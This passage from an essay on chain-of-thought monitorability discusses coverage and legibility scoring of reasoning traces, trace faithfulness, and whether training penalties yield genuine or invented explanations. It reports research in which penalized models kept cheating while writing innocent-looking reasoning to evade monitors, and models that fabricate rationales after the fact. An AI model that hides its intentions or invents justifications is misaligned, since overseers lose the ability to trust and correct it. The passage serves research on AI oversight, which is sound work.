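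One of their examples asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets full marks for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show how the model got 25. A trace that shows all the arithmetic but doesn't mention the Pythagorean theorem gets 3 for coverage. By this standard, the correct but unexplained appeal to symmetry in the coin-tossing problem would be legible but incomplete.

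The five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. These were 2025 models, and the scores are only for problems they solved. Low coverage means that a reader would have to supply some steps, not that the reasoning is bad, and how many steps depends on the reader. Emmons and colleagues note that the grading model's own ability determines which steps a trace may skip.

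High coverage doesn't show that the written reasons produced the answer. A model that picked an answer because of a hint and then wrote a complete derivation could get full marks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) therefore recommends that developers report separate tests of whether traces reflect the model's actual reasoning. It found that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of such tests.

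The coverage score has one exception for candor. A model that says it guessed at random on a multiple-choice question gets full marks, because its trace accurately describes how it chose. The exception doesn't apply to a model that writes "I recognize this pattern but can't say why", though that statement may be just as honest.

### Better reasons or invented ones

A developer who finds an unexplained judgment in a trace might want to penalize it in training, hoping that the model would then work out its reasons and write them down. But the model could instead reach the same judgment in the same way and add a plausible explanation. This would be similar to GPs using a risk calculator to justify a referral they had already decided on.

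The best evidence for the danger concerns penalties for writing something incriminating, not for giving no reason. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models penalized for bad reasoning in their traces still cheated but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. Davies and Bearman likewise warn that penalizing certain content gives models an incentive to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behavior. A model can avoid these penalties by leaving the incriminating content out, but to avoid a penalty for giving no reason, it would have to write more.

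Models can produce specific reasons that fit a conclusion. The physics monitors did so when a false answer led them to report errors in sound steps, and Astra's independent-looking rationales may be another example. Models don't seem to need a penalty for missing explanations to do this. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's traces.

There is also evidence that writing out reasons can improve a judgment. In the TIPS experiment, training helped step graders much more when they reasoned in writing first. The reward depended on whether the final verdict was correct, so written reasoning could raise it only by improving the verdicts. A reward for how complete an explanation looks doesn't test whether the verdict is correct. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on legibility and coverage because a measure can stop being useful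 once it becomes a target.

I suspect a penalty for low coverage would improve the stated reasons when a model needs to write to solve the problem, and would mostly produce invented ones when it already has its answer. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty, and give both misleading hints like Young's. If the penalized copy wrote more complete traces and mentioned the hints more often, the penalty would have made its traces more faithful. If its traces were more complete but it mentioned the hints no more often, while the hints still changed its answers, the additional reasons would be suspect.

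A developer could also let the model mark a judgment as unexplained, without penalty, and track how often such judgments turn out to be right. This would give the model less reason to invent an explanation. Researchers evaluated doctors' gut feelings in roughly this way. It would work only where someone eventually learns the right answer, and it would not tell a monitor why the model reached a particular judgment.
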